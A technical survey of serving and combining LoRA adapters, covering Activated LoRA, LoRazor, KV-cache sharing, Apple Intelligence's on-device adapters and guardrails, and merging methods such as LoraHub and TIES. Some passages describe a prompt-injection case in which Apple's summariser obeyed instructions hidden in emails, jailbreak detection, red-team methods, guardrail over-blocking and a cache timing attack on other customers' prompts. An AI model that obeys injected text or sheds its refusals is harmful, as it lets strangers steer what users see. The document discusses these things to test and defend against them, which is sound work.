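Developers have to train an adapter for this. They place a short activation sequence, such as a marker that opens a "certainty" turn, between the input and the desired output, and apply the adapter only from that sequence onward. The adapter learns to use the keys and values that the base model computed for the input. An ordinary adapter can alter those keys and values to make relevant information easier to find, but an activated one can only change how later tokens attend to them. Greenewald and colleagues found that this sometimes requires a higher rank, though they never needed more than 32. According to Hugging Face's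 PEFT documentation, such an adapter can't be merged into the base model because it applies to only part of the text.

Greenewald and colleagues compared activated and ordinary adapters on seven tasks with four models. The median difference in accuracy was zero, and ordinary adapters scored 0.6 percentage points higher on average. Individual results varied widely. With Llama 3.1 8B, the activated adapter scored 15 points higher than the ordinary one at classifying Bengali hate speech and 51 points lower at rewriting Hindi sentences. Some of the test sets had fewer than 20 questions, so the averages are a poor guide to how any particular adapter will perform.

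They also trained a jailbreak detector, which flags attempts to get around a model's safety training. The activated version caught 86.3% of these attempts and the ordinary one 89.8%, with false alarms near 1% for both. The activated detector therefore missed about a third more attacks, though Greenewald and colleagues consider the difference very small.

### How much time it saves

In speed tests on seven models with up to 14 billion parameters, the base model wrote 256 tokens and an adapter then wrote a 16-token evaluation. With 250-token prompts, activated adapters finished the evaluation 2 to 7 times as fast as ordinary ones. With the longest prompts, they were over 20 times as fast for most models. *Efficient Multi-Adapter LLM Serving via Cross-Model KV-Cache Reuse with Activated LoRA* (Li, Greenewald and colleagues, 2025) reports speedups of up to 58 times with 65,000-token prompts,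 in tests on models with 8, 70 and 123 billion parameters.

These figures cover only the adapter's step, and the base model's answer takes as long as before. The gain also shrinks when the server is so busy that it overwrites cached text before an adapter can reuse it. IBM's *Granite Switch*, a toolkit that packages a base model with a set of adapters, includes a benchmark closer to ordinary use, in which the model answers questions from retrieved documents in several steps. In that benchmark, 73% of the text that activated adapters needed was already in the cache, compared with 7% for ordinary adapters, and the wait for the first token fell from 2.08 to 0.64 seconds.

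Serving software needs some changes to share the cache. vLLM stores the cache in blocks and labels each block with a hash, a code computed from the block's tokens, the previous block's hash and other identifiers, including the adapter's. By default, the same text therefore has a different hash under each adapter, which prevents one adapter from using another's cache by mistake. Li, Greenewald and colleagues modified vLLM to leave the adapter's identifier out of the hash for blocks before the activation point, so the base model and all activated adapters can share those blocks.

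PEFT supports training and running activated adapters, and Granite Switch runs them in vLLM. IBM's Gabe Goodhart has written code for llama.cpp, an open-source program for running language models. The code handles an easily missed case where a user sends a query to the base model and then sends the same query with the adapter on. The server has to discard the keys and values it cached after the activation point, because those tokens now need adapted ones.

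IBM also supplies safety checks as adapters. According to IBM Research's *Building AI more like software*, these adapters make a separate guardrail model unnecessary. This saves memory, but the check uses the same base weights as the model it checks, so both may fail on the same inputs.

### LoRazor stops the adapter early

LoRazor, published in November 2026, starts with the adapter on and drops it partway through the answer. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LoRazor*, at Purdue University, keep the adapter active while the model processes the prompt. After each generation step, a small predictor takes the model's final internal vector $h_t$ and computes a score:

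$$s_t = w^\top h_t + b$$

If $s_t$ falls below a threshold $\tau$, the server releases the adapter, and the base model generates the rest of the answer. The server keeps the existing cache and never switches the adapter back on for that request.

Each adapter has its own predictor, with its own $w$ and $b$, trained on 128 requests. At up to eight points in each answer, the researchers let the model finish the answer twice, once with the adapter on and once with it off. They labelled a point as risky if only the answer finished with the adapter on was correct. They chose $\tau$ on separate data so that the server would skip the adapter for at least half of the generation steps. A simpler version has no predictor and releases the adapter after a fixed number of steps for each task.

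The tests used Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B with rank-8 adapters for four tasks. These are the accuracies for the Llama model, in per cent:

| Task | Base model alone | Adapter on prompt only | LoRazor | Adapter throughout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions | 38.0 | 52.6 | 87.3 | 90.0 |
| Database queries | 44.0 | 58.3 | 62.5 | 65.3 |
| Medical questions | 45.5 | 46.0 | 52.4 | 52.6 |
| School mathematics | 6.1 | 37.6 | 41.2 | 44.0 |

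Across both models, accuracy fell by 1.82 percentage points on average and by no more than 2.80 on any task. Turning the adapter off for the prompt and on for the answer did much more damage than many of the early releases. Activated LoRA works this way, which helps explain why it needs special training.

With 128 adapters, LoRazor handled 2.56 times as many requests per second as vLLM on the Llama model and 3.02 times as many on Mistral. Most of the gain came from a second component, which stops the GPU from reserving space for adapter work that no request needs. This component doesn't change which weights produce the answer, and on its own it raised throughput to 2.33 and 2.44 times that of vLLM. Early release added another 10% and 24%. With four adapters, the two components together raised throughput by 4% and 12%. An operator who worries about quality or safety could therefore leave early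 release off and keep most of the benefit.

### Which model wrote the answer?

With either method, one request can be processed with two sets of weights. In Activated LoRA, the base model processes the question and the adapted model generates the answer. LoRazor begins an answer with $W + \Delta W$ and finishes it with $W$, but after the switch the model still doesn't behave exactly like the base model, because it uses keys and values that the adapter produced.

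Those keys and values can carry much of the adapter's effect. On school mathematics, using the adapter only for the prompt raised the Llama model's accuracy from 6.1% to 37.6%, even though the base weights produced nearly all of the answer. On medical questions it made almost no difference. *KV-Cache Patching* (2026) uses this effect to trace where a fine-tuned behaviour arises, by swapping caches between a base model and its LoRA fine-tune.

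Neither *Activated LoRA* nor *LoRazor* measured refusals, so the effects on safety can only be inferred. An adapter that weakens refusals might still influence the model after it is switched off, through the cache and the text already generated. Alternatively, the base model might recover and break off a harmful answer. Testing the base model alone and the model with the adapter on throughout would not show which of these happens.

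With a safety adapter, the opposite worry is that LoRazor's predictor could release the adapter as soon as the task no longer depends on it, because the predictor's training labels record only whether the task answer was right.

A more informative test would send harmful prompts through the server with its production settings, including the release threshold, and repeat them whenever the operator changes that threshold. For activated adapters, the test should also place these prompts at the point in a conversation where the adapter normally starts. One advantage of Activated LoRA is that the base model's safety tests still apply to turns without the activation sequence, because the model is exactly the base model on those turns.

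### Keeping caches apart

Mixing adapters' caches makes answers unreliable. PEFT's documentation warns that once an activated adapter has generated text, the cache is "tainted" and the base model must not continue from it. LoRazor continues from such a cache anyway, at some loss of accuracy. It was tested with cache reuse between requests turned off, so the tests did not cover the next turn of a conversation, when the adapter would continue from a cache produced partly by itself and partly by the base model.

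Sharing a cache between customers creates a privacy problem, even when the keys and values are correct. A server responds faster to text it has already processed, so one customer can send a guess and learn from the response time whether somebody else recently sent the same text. In Addagada's measurements, a cached prefix of 2,119 tokens cut the wait for the first token from 149.6 to 32.8 milliseconds, a difference that is easy to detect. The risk is greatest for prompts that follow a known template and vary only in a name or an account number.

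If two customers each have their own ordinary adapter, vLLM's labels keep their caches apart, which incidentally gives some protection. Activated adapters remove that separation for all text before the activation point, so an operator who adopts them may need to isolate customers in another way.

Addagada's system, KVGov, does this by adding a salt to the first block's hash. The server computes the salt from the customer's identity and a secret key. Each block's hash depends on the previous one, so all of a customer's hashes differ from other customers' hashes, and a guess can never match another customer's text. Computing the salt adds about 1.3 microseconds per request. Addagada tested the defence only in simulation, where the attacks always worked without it and never worked with it. Both results follow from how the simulation was built, so the argument for KVGov depends on the design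 of the hash. vLLM's *prefix caching* documentation describes a similar, optional salt.

The salt prevents customers from sharing the cache of a common system prompt. Addagada proposes adding it only where customers' prompts begin to differ, and estimates that this would keep 93% of the time saved when all customers share 2,000 of 2,119 tokens. Nobody has measured this version on a real server, and it requires a setting that current serving software lacks.

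## Apple Intelligence: swappable adapters on consumer devices, 2024 to 2026

Apple Intelligence, the set of AI features that Apple announced in June 2024, brought LoRA adapters to phones, tablets and laptops. A phone has little memory, so Apple keeps one language model on the device and swaps in a different small adapter when the user switches features. Because a phone serves one person, it gains almost nothing from the batching that lets a server handle many users' requests at once.

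Apple trained the base model, the adapters for its own features and the guardrail models, so it could address safety in all three. In 2025 it gave up some of that control by letting app developers train adapters, but it withdrew this option a year later.

### One model for dozens of tasks

*Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2024), Apple's technical report on the system, describes an on-device model with 26 layers and about 3 billion parameters. For each task, Apple trains an adapter that changes every linear weight matrix in the attention and feed-forward layers. The device loads the adapter a feature needs, keeps it in memory for a while and swaps it for the next one. Apple designed the system for dozens of tasks. A larger model on Apple's servers also has adapters.

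Apple says a rank-16 adapter takes up tens of megabytes. The model's published dimensions imply about 22 million adapter parameters, or 45 MB at 16 bits each. The compressed base model takes up about 1.3 GB. Storing two dozen complete variants would take 31 GB, while storing one base model and two dozen adapters takes 2.4 GB. Switching is also faster because the device reads 45 MB from storage instead of 1.3 GB.

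On an iPhone 15 Pro, the model takes about 0.6 milliseconds to process each prompt token and then generates about 30 tokens per second. The adapters are applied to every prompt token, so a KV cache computed with one adapter cannot be reused with another. Processing the same 1,000-token email for a second feature would take another 0.6 seconds, which is tolerable for occasional use.

### Repairing a compressed model with an adapter

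A 16-bit copy of the on-device model would be more than 5 GB. To reduce it to 1.3 GB, Apple stores most weights in 4 bits. Every 16 rows or columns of a matrix share a table of 16 values, and each weight is stored as the index of an entry in that table. Some layers use only 2 bits, which brings the average to 3.7 bits per weight.

This rounding makes the model worse, so Apple trains an accuracy-recovery adapter to compensate. If $Q(W)$ is the compressed version of a weight matrix $W$, the adapter learns an update $\Delta W_{rec}$ such that

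$$Q(W) + \Delta W_{rec}$$

behaves as much like $W$ as possible. A low-rank update cannot undo every rounding error, but it can correct the ones that affect the output most. The training uses the same kinds of data as the base model's own training and about 10 billion tokens, or roughly 0.15% as many.

Apple's 2024 report gives these scores for the on-device model, as percentages of the uncompressed model's scores:

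| Bits per weight | Version | Precise instructions | Open-ended requests | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.7 | Compressed | 97.9 | 87.3 | 91.3 |
| 3.7 | With rank-16 recovery adapter | 100.6 | 94.8 | 96.0 |
| 3.5 | Compressed | 98.4 | 76.7 | 82.2 |
| 3.5 | With rank-16 recovery adapter | 98.8 | 94.7 | 92.1 |

On the two tests with large losses, the adapter recovered between 54% and 77% of what compression had cost.

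Apple's feature teams start from the recovery adapter rather than a zero update and train it further on the feature's own data. The repair and the specialisation therefore share one adapter and take no extra memory. The teams can choose a recovery adapter of rank 8, 16 or 32, and Apple considers 16 the best compromise between capacity and speed.

Removing the recovery adapter would leave the compressed model without the quality the adapter recovers, rather than restore the original model. The report includes no refusal rates for the compressed model, with or without the adapter. In its main comparisons with other companies' models, Apple tested its model with 16-bit weights and no adapter, a version that no iPhone runs.

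*Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models Tech Report 2025* (2025) describes a more aggressive version of the method. Apple cut the on-device model to 2 bits per weight, so each weight can take only four values before scaling. It simulated the rounding during training so the model could adjust, then added a recovery adapter. The model's score on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, still fell from 67.8 to 64.4.

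For the server model, Apple first moved the strongest components of each adapted weight matrix into the adapter, then compressed only the remainder. The server model's score fell by less than a point. But the frozen weights no longer contain the whole base model, because the adapter now holds part of what it learned, perhaps including some of its refusal training. If feature teams still start from the recovery adapter, as they did in 2024, their fine-tuning changes those components directly.

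### Safety in each layer

Apple's safety work starts with the base model, where more than 10% of the post-training data consisted of adversarial prompts or material about safety and sensitive topics. Apple wanted a baseline so that feature teams would not have to repeat the whole process for every adapter.

To test the baseline, human graders judged answers to over a thousand adversarial prompts, after Apple had removed the easy ones. Apple's models broke the rules less often than the open and commercial models in the comparison. The test probably favours Apple somewhat, since Apple wrote the rules and trained its models to follow them.

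Feature teams then add safety examples to each adapter's training data. This matters because even harmless fine-tuning can weaken refusals, as researchers have measured in open models. Apple defines safe behaviour differently for different features, so the examples differ too. Its list of sensitive content had 12 categories and 51 subcategories in 2024, but Apple does not block everything on it. A feature that works on the user's own text may be more permissive than one that produces content the user did not ask for. Someone who receives a threatening message, for example, still wants an accurate summary of it rather than a refusal. A plain refusal rate is therefore a poor measure for many of these adapters.

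Guardrail models check text before it reaches the main model and check the answer afterwards. According to Apple's second report, by 2025 they had training data for individual languages and "a multilingual adapter". The guardrails apparently use LoRA too, though Apple does not say which base model they run on. If they run on the model they protect, both could fail on the same inputs, as with IBM's safety adapters. Apple can also list particular terms for special handling. For example, a slur in a prompt may trigger a warning in the writing tools or stop the device from generating a custom emoji.

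Apple also employs red teams, people who try to make the system misbehave. Each tester is given a category of harm and a method of attack, has a fixed number of turns to elicit content in that category from the model, and rates the result. Testers start with the base model and also test individual features, with instructions specific to each feature. Automated tools generate more attacks. Apple uses the findings to revise its policies and test sets, and uses some of the examples in training.

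The design is sensible, but neither technical report separates the effects of its parts, so outside readers cannot tell how often a feature adapter would give bad answers without its safety examples, or how many bad answers the guardrails catch.

### The summarisation adapter

Apple described one feature adapter in detail, the one that summarises emails, messages and notifications. The base model could already summarise, but it did not strictly follow the style Apple's designers had specified.

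Apple gathered sample texts from public datasets, vendors and its own staff, and used the larger server model to summarize them. It used simple rules to remove summaries with the wrong length, format or point of view, and other models for harder checks, such as whether a summary followed from the original text. According to the 2024 report, the filters reduced the data by an order of magnitude.

When an email contained a question or an instruction, the on-device model might answer or obey it instead of summarising the email, so a stranger could have influenced what appeared on the phone by sending one. The server model did not do this, so Apple selected a large set of such texts, had the server model summarise them, and added the summaries to the adapter's training data. This fine-tuning was meant to make the adapted model safer than its base model, but Apple published no before-and-after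 figure.

Human graders rated each summary on five criteria, including harmfulness. A poor rating on any one criterion made the overall rating poor. In a separate test with adversarial examples, Apple found that the adapter did not amplify sensitive content in over 99% of cases.

That figure is encouraging but hard to interpret, because Apple did not give the number of examples, define amplification or report how the base model did on the same test. Notification summaries also appear without the user asking for each one, so even a low failure rate could affect many people. Still, Apple tested the adapted variant and not just the base model.

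### Adapters from app developers

In 2025 Apple opened the on-device model to app developers through the Foundation Models framework and released a toolkit for training rank-32 adapters. Apple's *Foundation Models adapter training* recommends 100 to 1,000 examples for a basic task and at least 5,000 for a complex one. Training required a Mac with 32 GB of memory or a Linux machine with GPUs. Apple advised developers to train an adapter only if better prompts or letting the model call outside tools did not work.

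Members of Apple's developer programme could train an adapter and test it locally without special permission. To ship one in an app, they had to request an entitlement from Apple. Apple could therefore decide who distributed adapters, but its page doesn't mention inspecting the adapters themselves.

Each adapter worked with only one version of the base model, because an adapter's $\Delta W$ is trained against a particular $W$. Adding it to a different one produces a model that nobody has trained or tested. *Foundation Models Custom Adapters*, a developer's guide (Crosley, 2026), reports that an app without a compatible adapter got an error when it ran, so a mismatch would not go unnoticed. Developers had to retrain, retest and republish their adapters after every model update, but this meant users got the same combination of adapter and base model that the developers had tested.

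How this worked in practice is less clear. Apple's *SystemLanguageModel* documentation lists two model versions within OS 26, one for releases 26.0 to 26.3 and another for 26.4. But Apple lists only one full toolkit release for that period, and its model files should match only one model version.

Apple told developers to evaluate their adapters for safety as well as quality, and the training data format had fields meant to improve safety. Developers thus became responsible for adding safety examples and testing the finished adapter, both of which Apple did for its own features. Since an adapter can work against the base model's refusals, only the guardrails remained fully under Apple's control.

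### Guardrails around a custom adapter

The framework applied its guardrails automatically. According to WWDC Notes, which summarises Apple's sessions for developers, the guardrails screened the developer's instructions, the prompts and the model's calls to outside tools. They also filtered the model's answers, even when the input had passed. If a guardrail blocked something, the app received an error that it could handle.

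A model with an adapter loaded still ran within this guardrail system. According to Apple's description, quoted by Crosley, the function that created an adapted model had separate settings for the adapter and the guardrails. The sample code in the guide specifies only the adapter, so a default level of protection presumably applied. An adapter could change how the model answered, but the guardrails were set in the app's code.

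Developers could partly relax the guardrails with a setting that is more permissive when an app rewrites or summarises existing text. According to a forum post, *False-positive guardrail blocks guided generation for sports data*, this setting applies to plain text, while output in a fixed data structure gets the default guardrails. In the case it describes, the guardrails had blocked sports data, apparently because of the name of the snooker player Judd Trump.

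In another thread, *Model Guardrails Too Restrictive?*, a developer reported that iOS 27 frequently blocked harmless analysis of songs and gave different results for identical requests. A respondent asked developers to include their Siri language when reporting problems, because the guardrails depend partly on locale. These are complaints rather than measurements, and people rarely post about filters that work. But they illustrate a drawback of this arrangement. Developers cannot train away a guardrail's mistakes, for the same reason that a bad adapter cannot weaken the guardrail.

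Apple's 2025 report describes the guardrails as a base level of safety but includes no test of how well they would contain an adapter that had lost its refusals altogether.

### A fifth of the size of the model

Each developer adapter took up about 160 MB. The base model's three billion weights took up 750 MB at 2 bits each, so an adapter was about 21% of the size of the model it modified. Apple's own rank-16 adapters in 2024 were between 3% and 4% of the size of their base model.

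The increase comes partly from the doubled rank and partly from the smaller base model. Apple had compressed the base model's weights to 2 bits each, whereas its 2024 adapters used 16 bits per parameter. If the developer adapters also used 16 bits, a 160 MB adapter has about 80 million parameters, or 2.7% as many as the base model. The adapter was therefore still small by parameter count, though not in megabytes.

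This considerably weakens the storage argument for adapters. For $N$ variants, separate copies of the model take up $750N$ megabytes, while a shared model with adapters takes up $750 + 160N$. Ten variants would therefore take up 7.5 GB as separate copies and 2.35 GB with adapters, which is about 3.2 times less. The saving cannot exceed 750/160, or about 4.7 times, however many adapters a device holds. By comparison, the server with a thousand adapters for an 8-billion-parameter model needed 71 times less memory than separate copies would have. A phone with five adapted apps would hold more adapter data than base-model data.

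Crosley quotes Apple's warning that adapters use a lot of storage and do not suit most apps. Apple also told developers to keep adapters out of the app's main download, so the device would fetch only the adapter that matched its model version.

The saving in working memory was larger than these figures suggest. Gubarenko's *iOS 26* reports that, according to an answer in an Apple question-and-answer session, the model takes about 1.2 GB once loaded. This exceeds the 750 MB estimate, presumably because a running model needs memory for more than its 2-bit weights. An app with its own model of the same kind would need that much memory again, on a device that may already have Apple's model loaded.

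### The end of developer adapters

Apple stopped supporting developer adapters with OS 27, the generation of operating systems it announced in June 2026. Its toolkit page now lists version 26.0.0 as the last release and as incompatible with OS 27 and later. In the Apple forum thread *Adapter Training Toolkit*, a developer whose apps relied on adapters asked whether a new version was coming and was told that Apple no longer supports adapters as of OS 27.

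Apple gave no reason in either place. Developers had little warning, since in early May Crosley was still quoting Apple's promise of a new toolkit for every model update. Apple's current documentation lists ready-made specialisations, such as one for tagging content, but no function for loading an adapter.

The third generation of Apple's models, which it built with Google, includes two that run on devices. AFM 3 Core is again a dense model with 3 billion parameters, so it uses all of them for every token. AFM 3 Core Advanced has 20 billion parameters and uses between 1 and 4 billion at a time. Apple says the full model stays in flash storage, which is large but slow to read.

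When a prompt arrives, a small, dense part of the model processes it and selects a set of experts. The device loads any selected experts that are not already in working memory, combines the full set with shared experts that are always active, and runs the result like a smaller dense model. Most mixture-of-experts models choose new experts for every token, but flash storage is too slow to load them that often, so this model revises its choice only occasionally. Apple fixes the number of active parameters for each use, such as 1 billion for dictation and the new synthetic voices.

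Like adapter swapping, this loads a limited set of weights into memory for the task at hand. However, Apple trains all the experts as part of its model, and app developers cannot add their own. The selection of experts depends on the prompt. Apple can therefore run its safety tests on the complete system, whereas a developer's adapter added weights that Apple had not trained.

In this overview of the new models, Apple mentions adapters only for image editing on its servers, including a Photos tool called Spatial Reframing. It does not say whether its text features still use them. The safety measures it lists are post-training in many languages, guardrail models for individual languages and human red teaming. Apple said a technical report would follow later in the summer.

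Developers who still want a specialised model on OS 27 can connect a different one to the framework, as Apple's *Bring an LLM provider to the Foundation Models framework* (2026) explains. If that model runs on the device, it needs its own complete set of weights, so the developer loses the benefit of sharing Apple's base model. The developer also loses Apple's refusal training and has to find a model with adequate refusal training of its own.

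## LoraHub: combining several adapters at once

Apple's devices and S-LoRA's servers apply one adapter to each request. *LoraHub* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) combines several to handle a new task without training a new adapter. The user supplies about five examples of the task, and LoraHub searches for a mixture of existing adapters that suits them. Huang and colleagues imagined a marketplace where people would share or sell adapters and anyone with an ordinary computer could combine them.

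### Searching for a mixture

Huang and colleagues trained rank-16 adapters for tasks from a collection of nearly 200. Their base model was FLAN-T5-large, a Google model with under a billion parameters that could already follow instructions. For each new task, LoraHub picks 20 adapters at random and gives adapter $i$ a weight $w_i$ between −1.5 and 1.5. All the weights start at zero, so the search for weights begins with the unmodified base model.

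At each step, LoraHub combines the adapters using the current weights, runs the model on the five examples and computes

$$L + 0.05\sum_{i=1}^{20}|w_i|$$

Here $L$ is higher when the model gives less probability to the correct answers. The second term penalises large weights, which makes it harder for an extreme mixture to fit five examples by luck. An evolutionary search algorithm tries different sets of weights and concentrates on the regions that score well. After at most 40 steps, LoraHub keeps the best mixture found.

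Ordinary training computes gradients, which show how a small change in each trainable number would affect the error. LoraHub sets only 20 numbers, so it can work without gradients. It needed about 5 GB of memory, compared with 34 GB for training a LoRA adapter, and took less than a minute on an A100 GPU.

The test used Big-Bench Hard, a set of 27 tasks that language models then found difficult. These are the average scores, in per cent, over three runs with different examples:

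| Method | Score | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|
| Base model without examples | 27.0 | 112 |
| Best-matching single adapter | 31.7 | not reported |
| LoraHub | 34.7 | 112 |
| Base model with five examples in the prompt | 37.3 | 598 |
| New LoRA adapter trained on five examples | 37.7 | 112 |
| Full fine-tuning on five examples | 42.1 | 112 |

LoraHub therefore did better than any single adapter chosen by its error on the examples, but worse than putting the examples in the prompt. It needed less computation per question than prompting, because a prompt with examples was more than five times as long and the model had to process it every time. LoraHub therefore made most sense for a task that would recur thousands of times.

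The gain over the base model was also uneven. LoraHub scored below the base model on 10 of the 27 tasks, and three multiple-choice tasks account for about 70% of the gain. The base model had scored 0, 0 and 6.7 on those three, far worse than guessing, so it was probably giving its answers in the wrong form. LoraHub raised the scores to between 45 and 63. Much of what the adapters contributed may have been the right answer format rather than new reasoning ability.

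Results depended heavily on which 20 adapters LoraHub happened to draw. Choosing the 20 with the lowest error on the examples raised the average only slightly, to 35.4. Huang and colleagues separately tested adding an adapter trained on the target task. The search gave it the largest weight, and the mixture did slightly better than that adapter alone.

LoraHub uses the same mixture of adapters for every input in a task. In *Instance-Level Dynamic LoRAs Composition for Cross-Task Generalization*, Wang, He and colleagues (2024) instead chose adapters separately for each input, and their method outperformed LoraHub on 16 of the 27 tasks.

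### Adding updates or adding matrices

There are two ways to add a pair of adapters, and they give different models. Leaving out the constant $\alpha/r$, an engineer can add the finished updates:

$$\Delta W = B_1A_1 + B_2A_2$$

Or the engineer can add the small matrices and then multiply:

$$(B_1 + B_2)(A_1 + A_2) = B_1A_1 + B_2A_2 + B_1A_2 + B_2A_1$$

The last two products are cross terms. $B_1A_2$ detects the input patterns the second adapter learned but produces the output the first adapter learned, a pairing that never occurred in training.

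Take two rank-1 adapters for a 2 by 2 weight matrix:

$$B_1A_1 = \begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}2 & 0\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}2 & 0\\0 & 0\end{pmatrix}, \qquad B_2A_2 = \begin{pmatrix}0\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0 & 4\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0 & 0\\0 & 4\end{pmatrix}$$

Adding the updates gives

$$\begin{pmatrix}2 & 0\\0 & 4\end{pmatrix}$$

while adding the small matrices first gives

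$$\begin{pmatrix}1\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}2 & 4\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}2 & 4\\2 & 4\end{pmatrix}$$

For the input $(1, 0)$, the first adapter alone changes the output by $(2, 0)$ and the second does nothing. Summing their updates also gives $(2, 0)$. The other method gives $(2, 2)$ because the cross term $B_2A_1$ adds $(0, 2)$, which neither adapter produces alone.

The rank differs too. The sum of the updates can have rank up to $r_1 + r_2$, and in the example it has rank 2. Adding the small matrices requires adapters of equal rank and keeps the result at that rank.

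LoraHub adds the small matrices, each multiplied by its adapter's weight. For two adapters the result is

$$w_1^2B_1A_1 + w_2^2B_2A_2 + w_1w_2(B_1A_2 + B_2A_1)$$

Each adapter's own update is multiplied by the square of its weight, so a negative weight changes only the signs of cross terms and cannot subtract what the adapter learned. With 20 adapters, there are 20 such updates and 380 cross terms, each combining matrices from two different adapters. LoraHub can tolerate this because its search evaluates the whole mixture, including the cross terms. A method that adds the matrices without testing the result would not detect any harm the cross terms cause.

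Averaging avoids an oversized update by dividing by the number of adapters, at the price of weakening each one. In the example, the average of the two updates is

$$\begin{pmatrix}1 & 0\\0 & 2\end{pmatrix}$$

so each adapter works at half strength. If the engineer averages the small matrices instead, each adapter's own update falls to a quarter of its strength, and the cross terms come on top. For 20 adapters the figures are 5% and 0.25%. Similar adapters suffer less, since their updates reinforce one another, and averaging identical copies changes nothing.

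A server can run either kind of combination unmerged. To add updates, it places $B_1$ and $B_2$ side by side and stacks $A_1$ on top of $A_2$, which produces one larger adapter. *Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory* (2026) notes that dividing all the small matrices by $\sqrt{N}$ before joining $N$ adapters this way gives the exact average of their updates. However, twenty rank-16 adapters become one of rank 320, and large ranks slow a server down.

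### Interference, and two ways to reduce it

Adapters can interfere with each other even without cross terms. *TIES-Merging* (Yadav, Tam and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways this happens. Two updates may change the same weight in opposite directions and partly cancel. Or one update may need a large change to a weight that hardly matters to the others, and averaging it with their small changes pulls it towards zero.

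TIES processes each entry of the updates in three steps. Suppose three adapters would change one weight by 0.6, −0.4 and 0.02. Plain averaging gives about 0.07, which matches none of the three changes.

TIES first trims each update by keeping the largest 20% of its entries and setting the rest to zero, which here removes the 0.02. It then chooses the sign with the larger total, which is positive (0.6 against 0.4), and averages only the non-zero values with that sign, which gives 0.6. The adapter whose update was 0.6 keeps its full effect, but the one whose update was −0.4 gets a change in the wrong direction.

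TIES requires no training, and its default settings require no data, though a validation set helps to tune them. In an experiment that combined fully fine-tuned T5-large models, TIES scored 76.9 on average across several tasks, adding scaled updates scored 73.3, and a single model trained on all the tasks together scored 88.1. With (IA)³, another type of small adapter, the scores were 66.4 for TIES, 63.9 for scaled addition and 73.1 for joint training.

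DARE, which Yu, Yu and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Language Models are Super Mario*, drops entries at random. It sets each entry of an update to zero with probability $p$ and divides the survivors by $1 - p$. If $p$ is 0.9, an entry of 0.002 becomes zero nine times out of ten and 0.02 otherwise, so its expected value is still

$$0.9 \times 0 + 0.1 \times 0.02 = 0.002$$

Each output of a layer sums thousands of such entries, so their random errors largely cancel. Yu and colleagues could remove 90%, and sometimes 99%, of the weight changes in fully fine-tuned models with little loss. The method failed on models with extensive further pretraining, whose weights had changed by around 0.03 rather than 0.002.

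If DARE keeps a random tenth of the entries in each of two updates, only 1% of positions hold a value from both, so direct collisions become rare. But the expected sum of the thinned updates is the same as the ordinary sum, so simply adding them spreads the conflict over different weights without removing it on average. Combining DARE with TIES does change the expected result, because TIES treats zeros and signs specially. DARE needs no training data and runs on an ordinary CPU.

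TIES and DARE fit LoRA awkwardly because zeroing most entries of a low-rank update usually leaves a matrix that is no longer low-rank. The server then has to merge that matrix into the base weights or store it at full size. Applying TIES or DARE to $A$ and $B$ separately keeps the adapter small enough to run unmerged but brings back the cross terms.

Tests on LoRA adapters have given mixed results on whether these methods help. In *FroM* (2025), a combination of three adapters for language-understanding tasks scored 69.9 with scaled addition, 64.4 with TIES and 57.1 with DARE followed by TIES. *Continual Model Routing in Evolving Model Hubs* (2026) found TIES slightly ahead of both DARE and averaging, but accuracy fell with all three methods as more adapters were merged.

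### Learned weights and gates

Prabhakar, Li and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA Soups*, add the updates themselves and learn how much each should count at each layer:

$$\Delta W^{(l)} = \alpha_1^{(l)}B_1A_1 + \alpha_2^{(l)}B_2A_2$$

Here $l$ is the layer, and $\alpha_1^{(l)}$ and $\alpha_2^{(l)}$ are weights between 0 and 1. The adapters stay frozen while a short training run adjusts only these weights. The run uses about 5% of the adapters' original training data, so the method needs no examples of the combined task. However, someone who downloads adapters from a public site may not have that data.

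The main test combined a mathematics adapter and a programming adapter on Llama-7B. The model had to solve school mathematics problems with large numbers by writing a short Python program. The base model solved 5.9% of them, the programming adapter 8.0% and the mathematics adapter 14.2%. One adapter trained on both datasets, with twice the rank to keep the comparison fair, solved 18.8%. The learned combination of the two adapters solved 21.1%.

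Prabhakar and colleagues argue that some of these solutions must come from combining the two skills. The programming adapter added 2.1 percentage points to the base model's score and the mathematics adapter added 8.3, so between them they should solve at most 16.3% of the problems. The combination solved about 5% more. But the 16.3% limit assumes that each adapter still solved every problem the base model could. If not, the two could have solved up to 22.2% between them, and the argument fails. The gain over joint training doesn't depend on this assumption.

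Joint training worked better than merging when there were three skills. In a test of robustness to differently formatted prompts, one adapter trained on all three formats did better than three adapters combined by any of the merging methods tested.

All these methods fix their weights before the model sees a question. A gate sets them while the model runs. *SAMoRA* (2026) gives the general form for $N$ adapters:

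$$y = Wx + \sum_{i=1}^{N} g_i(x)\,B_iA_ix$$

The gate is a small trained network that computes each $g_i$ from the input. In *X-LoRA* (Buehler and Buehler, 2024), it computes separate weights for every token and layer from the model's internal vectors. An answer about a protein could therefore draw mostly on a biology adapter in one sentence and a mechanics adapter in the next. Other developers use gates to control when a safety adapter acts.

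X-LoRA keeps the trained adapters and learns only the gate, which still takes training data. It also makes answering slower. Stewart and Buehler's *Molecular analysis and design using generative artificial intelligence via multi-agent modeling* describes a 7-billion-parameter version that uses two passes, one to produce the internal vectors that the gate reads and another to run the model with the chosen weights. Because these weights change from token to token, the adapters can't be merged into one fixed set of weights.

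In Prabhakar and colleagues' mathematics test, a gate of this general kind did worse than fixed weights for each layer, even though the gate is more flexible.

The methods differ considerably in what they ask of an operator:

| Method | Data | Computation | Can it run unmerged? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding or averaging updates | None | Almost none | Yes, but the ranks add up |
| LoraHub | About five examples of the new task | Up to 40 search steps, no gradients | Yes, at the original rank |
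| TIES | None, or a validation set | Sorting and comparing entries | Only compactly if applied to $A$ and $B$ |
| DARE | None, or a validation set | Random dropping | Only compactly if applied to $A$ and $B$ |
| LoRA Soups | A sample of each adapter's training data | A short training run | Yes, but the ranks add up |
| X-LoRA | Training data for the gate | Gate training, then two passes when answering | Yes, and it has to |

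### A test with 958 public adapters

LoraHub's marketplace now exists in a loose sense, since people have uploaded hundreds of thousands of adapters to the Hugging Face Hub. *The Appeal and Reality of Recycling LoRAs with Adaptive Merging* (Liu, Je and colleagues, 2026) tested whether combining such adapters is useful. They collected 958 adapters for Llama 3.1 8B-Instruct and tried to improve the model on 62 tasks, with 100 examples of each.

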